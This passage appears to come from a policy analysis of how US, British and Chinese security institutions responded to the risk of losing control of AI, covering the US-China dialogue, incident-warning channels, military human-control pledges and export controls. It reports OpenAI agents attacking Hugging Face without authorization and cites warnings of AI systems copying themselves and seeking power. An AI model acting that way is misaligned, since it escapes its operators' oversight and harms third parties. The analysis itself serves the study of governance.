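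Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and new chairs will take over the armed services committees in January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her bill comes closer to the researchers' central worry than anything in the defence acts. But it would regulate companies, and Trump opposes federal regulation of AI.

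Years of warnings, along with the incidents themselves, may have shaped the response since July by teaching officials what kind of event they were facing. An official who had never heard of loss of control might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary hack with an unusual culprit. We could test this by checking whether the offices that researchers had briefed before July reacted sooner, or differently, than those they had not. Without such a comparison, we can say only that the White House did more in the five months after the incidents than in the eighteen months of argument before them.

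The table lists each change in order of date, including those that fail the test.

| Change | Date | Does it concern loss of control? | Evidence that researchers caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum | October 2024 | Partly, through tests for autonomous malicious behaviour | Moderate: a former DeepMind employee helped to write it |
| British institute renamed | February 2025 | No, but its work on the subject grew | None for the name; strong for the work, which researchers did themselves |
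| American institute converted | June 2025 | No; the new list of risks omitted it | None; the change of government explains it |
| MI5 chief's speech | October 2025 | Yes, but with no new money or powers | Weak: he named the institute as a partner |
| Steering committee on AGI | December 2025 | Partly, through human override | Moderate: ARI says it helped to shape both versions |
| Pentagon AI strategy | January 2026 | Only to rank it below speed | None |
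| Pentagon's break with Anthropic | Early 2026 | No; the limits covered surveillance and autonomous weapons | The company set the limits and the Pentagon rejected them |
| Incident reporting in the House defence bill | May 2026, not yet law | Possibly, if agents misbehave in military systems | None known |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Yes, but for companies | Weak: the incidents fit better, though researchers had long proposed audits |
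| Executive Order 14434 | September 2026 | No | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Partly, through its review of AI failures | Weak: it followed both the incidents and the September warnings |

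## Has cooperation with rivals entered security policy?

A government can take loss of control seriously and still refuse to cooperate with a rival on it. It may see control as an engineering problem to solve at home, or expect the rival to cheat, as Aschenbrenner did. Defenders of engagement want officials to take an interest in cooperation as well as heed the warning about loss of control.

Cooperation with rivals has entered security policy when a security institution accepts a limit or a duty towards a rival that it would not have accepted otherwise, and the rival has some way of checking. Talks alone don't show this, since governments also talk to rivals to find out what they are doing. The United States and China reached several understandings about AI between 2024 and late 2026, but none clearly meets both conditions.

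### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California the previous November. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office without holding a second round.

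Some safety researchers were already meeting Chinese counterparts unofficially, though none led either delegation. Such meetings let experts try out ideas that their governments can later adopt or disown. In 2023, staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. That October, a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began bringing together senior computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China.

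At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed several red lines for AI. Two were about loss of control: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should seek undue power. The official talks followed two months later, but neither government's public account of them mentioned these red lines.

Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American side had proposed this. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment for their own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Unofficial talks on AI and international security, held since 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, may have helped here too. The participants were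 mostly strategists and former officials rather than people who worked on loss of control.

The Lima statement fits Seth Baum's 2018 advice to start with the nuclear weapons community. It addresses a military accident in which a machine misreads warning data and nobody can overrule it. It does much less about an AI system that escapes its operators' control, since such a system would act without authorization. It also required very little of either government. Neither had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

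### A dialogue run by trade officials

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A hawk could accept that reason without wanting to cooperate on anything. The agreement came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the decision to talk.

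The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the session was part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

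One advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators had already met eight times, whereas China has broken off military talks during disputes, as it did over Taiwan in 2022. But neither a treasury secretary nor a vice-premier who handles trade can commit their own country's military to anything. AI safety also shares the agenda with tariffs and chips, so either side could withhold cooperation on safety to get its way on trade.

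During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which differ more in wording than in substance. The two sides' accounts of their next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less alike.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
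|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI at the Shenzhen summit | Humans must be involved in military decisions | Both countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Rules for the whole world | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

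The "super intelligence" dialogue between the US and China may not cover systems far more capable than people, because the Trump administration uses that term for all AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's own text still called it AI.

The warning channel is the part most likely to cover loss of control. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as a way for each country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

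If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a Chinese company, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers and blamed the American government. A warning from Washington could have corrected them, but Washington could not have sent one for about a week, because OpenAI took that long to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

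A government may also prefer not to send a warning. An alert would admit that a national champion had failed and reveal to the rival some of what the company's newest system can do. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar commitment in 1971 to notify each other of accidental nuclear explosions, but an explosion is much harder to hide than a misbehaving program. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, each government can decide that an incident was not serious.

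Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also listed shared testing methods among the aims. This would address loss of control if the tests checked, for example, whether a model can copy itself without permission, but not if they only checked whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. The American centre that would presumably supply the methods has had instructions since 2025 to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and weapons.

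Some outsiders wanted the US-China AI dialogue to produce duties rather than an exchange of methods. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments had scheduled the second session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. It is unclear whether officials met that day or what they discussed. An Associated Press story published by WPXI on 1 December, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, reviewed the year's summits without mentioning an AI session, but the story was about business.

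### Humans in military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding deals most directly with armed forces. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. If both armed forces adopted this as a rule, it would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

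There is little sign that cooperation with rivals has entered security policy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), said Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentioned no military rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

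The wording also leaves the most important question open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm every strike. If approval of the operation is enough, an officer could send out a thousand drones with one order and let them choose their targets. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons would already satisfy a fairly loose reading, so the understanding might not require the Pentagon to change anything.

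Meanwhile, American plans for autonomous weapons continued. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reported that on 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced a bill in June to preserve human accountability in American weapons systems, but Congress had not passed it. Such a law could bind the United States to the presidents' promise even if China did not reciprocate.

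The two accounts of Shenzhen also concern different dangers. Bessent described a limit on what commanders may delegate to machines, while Xi's more general phrase could cover machines that nobody can control. Xi's phrase comes closer to addressing what safety researchers fear, though the American promise is easier to turn into orders. Neither government publicly adopted the other's version.

### What researchers asked for in 2026

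The researchers who discussed decisive advantage most openly wanted much more cooperation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, proposed that the United States and China slow down together and each verify that the other was doing so. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, also called for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay whose third and last step was global cooperation. He was asking Washington to deal with a rival government, though in 2024 he had wanted democracies to gain a lead over their rivals.

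Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and by then ran AI at Meta, published an essay on 22 November warning about superintelligence. According to VOA, he found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they were, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Her demand was about American laboratories, which raises the familiar objection that China would carry on alone, an objection that a verified joint slowdown is meant to answer.

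Verification would require far more of both governments than anything they had announced. Each would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and whether a large data centre was training a forbidden system or serving ordinary customers. Each would also have to let foreigners learn some of this about its own facilities. The warning channel requires a government to disclose only what it chooses, and only after something has gone wrong.

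Trump's replies were mixed. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. These remarks are compatible if he objects to a global regulator but will consider modest rules agreed with China. A slowdown would still fail his condition about lost value, because investors have paid for AI companies to grow quickly. China would accept a global framework. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, endorsed both the bilateral dialogue and the UN's role.

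At a press conference on 20 November, Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" with China and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The subject was AI in general, as with Putin's remark in 2017, so although the second comment sounds like the prize view, Trump may have meant markets, armies or both. The remarks show that a president can announce cooperation and a contest for supremacy in the same appearance.

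Bessent reconciled the two by separating the race, in which the country "must stay ahead", from human involvement in military operations, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". Mark Beall's two-race argument had divided the subject differently, placing superintelligence among the matters that rivals needed to discuss. Bessent was willing to exchange testing methods and incident warnings with China, but he still described AI development as a race that America had to lead, so he had either not heard Beall's argument or not accepted it.

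It is also hard to credit researchers with the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed to talk before both the July proposal and Amodei's essay. Researchers may have influenced the warning channel, which the governments announced thirteen days after the essay. In September 2024, the scientists in the International Dialogues had called for agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, so the idea was available. But the attack on Hugging Face had just given both governments a reason to want such a channel, and nobody involved has said publicly where the idea for it came from.

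### Export controls as a test of the alliance

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the clearest case of safety researchers and hawks supporting the same policy. People with links to the safety movement helped to shape the October 2022 controls, and Amodei and Beall later argued for strict ones. Their reasons only partly overlapped with those of hawks. Hawks want a lead over China for its own sake, whereas a safety researcher might want the controls to buy time for safety work or to reduce the number of projects that could go wrong.

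The two groups can work together until someone has to decide what the lead is for. Under a cooperative policy, the United States would tell China how it could get the controls relaxed, such as by accepting inspections, or would commit to using some of its own lead to work on safety. American officials did neither. A month before the 2022 export controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

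Under Trump, the controls followed commercial and political pressures instead. His administration first loosened them and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-tier AI chip. After the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the new rules also covered foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Neither change depended on how well anyone could control AI. The researchers had helped to bring about the controls but had no visible say in how officials used them.

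People who think controls and joint governance are compatible can point to the same week, when Washington tightened the rules on Monday and Xi received Trump warmly on Thursday and called for more coordination on AI safety. Western countries also restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the superpowers' negotiations over nuclear weapons. Controls might even make an agreement easier to verify. American senators have proposed that exported chips carry a way to confirm their location, and an inspector checking a joint slowdown would want the same information.

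Beijing has reason to see such a device differently. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had hidden features that would let outsiders track or disable them. A tool designed to enforce one country's restrictions is poorly suited to mutual inspection, unless the rival helps design it and can use it too.

The opposing view, which David Sacks argued within the administration, is that controls drive China to develop AI independently, which removes both American influence and American knowledge. Bessent's remark that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips gives this view some support, though he thought China was probably many years behind. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*, Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, including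 the H200, to China. But the controls did not start China's drive for independence, though they have probably hastened it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls.

Controls also affect whether China would trust an American offer to slow down. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state weighs its confidence that its rival will hold back against what it expects to gain by racing alone. Suppose China values that gain at 9, and so needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that the United States will hold back. If it is only 40 per cent confident, it races. If a shortage of chips cuts the expected gain to 7, China needs only 25 per cent confidence and can hold back. But if the controls also convince Chinese leaders that America intends to dominate them, and their confidence falls to 20 per cent, they will still race, though with fewer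 chips.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect. Chinese officials' public statements suggest that the loss of trust is real. They brought up American restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, and Guo called the measures of November 2026 "economic coercion". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing was threatening countermeasures. Even so, China kept the AI dialogue on its agenda after the new controls, so the damage has not ended cooperation.

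The policy lacks an explicit offer to relax controls in return for verified limits, and a researcher who supports the controls for safety could ask for one. Hawks would probably oppose the offer because it would give away part of the lead they supported the controls to protect. If the researcher asks for the controls first and the offer later, the hawks will already have the controls they wanted.

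### Chinese official language on loss of control

Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control restated an existing position. He had told Trump at the White House in September that the two leading AI powers shared a responsibility for this, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Almost the same phrase appears in ethical norms for AI that a committee under China's science ministry issued in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The committee wanted people to be able to stop an AI system at any time. China repeated the phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

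A promise to keep AI under human control may refer to preventing what safety researchers call loss of control, but it could also serve other purposes. Chinese officials also call technology "controllable" when foreigners can't cut off its supply or tamper with it, and the Communist Party wants control over what AI systems say about politics.

In its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. A revision in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and treated such a loss as a possible threat to human survival.

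The list of dangers strongly resembles international safety research, and the first edition came out six months after the scientists' meeting in Beijing proposed its red lines. Chinese scientists helped to write them, so the ideas may have reached the committee through those scientists. China also has its own research on the subject, including a December 2024 report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai that two openly available models could copy themselves without human help.

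The general commitment to human control therefore seems to have originated in China, while scientific exchange with foreigners probably contributed to the detailed account of how control might fail. American safety researchers may deserve some credit for discussing loss of control with other scientists, but they could do that without discussing decisive advantage.

The framework is also guidance for AI developers and users, not military doctrine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. A Chinese company could follow the framework's advice on self-copying models and still sell the army a system that gives officers only a few seconds to object.
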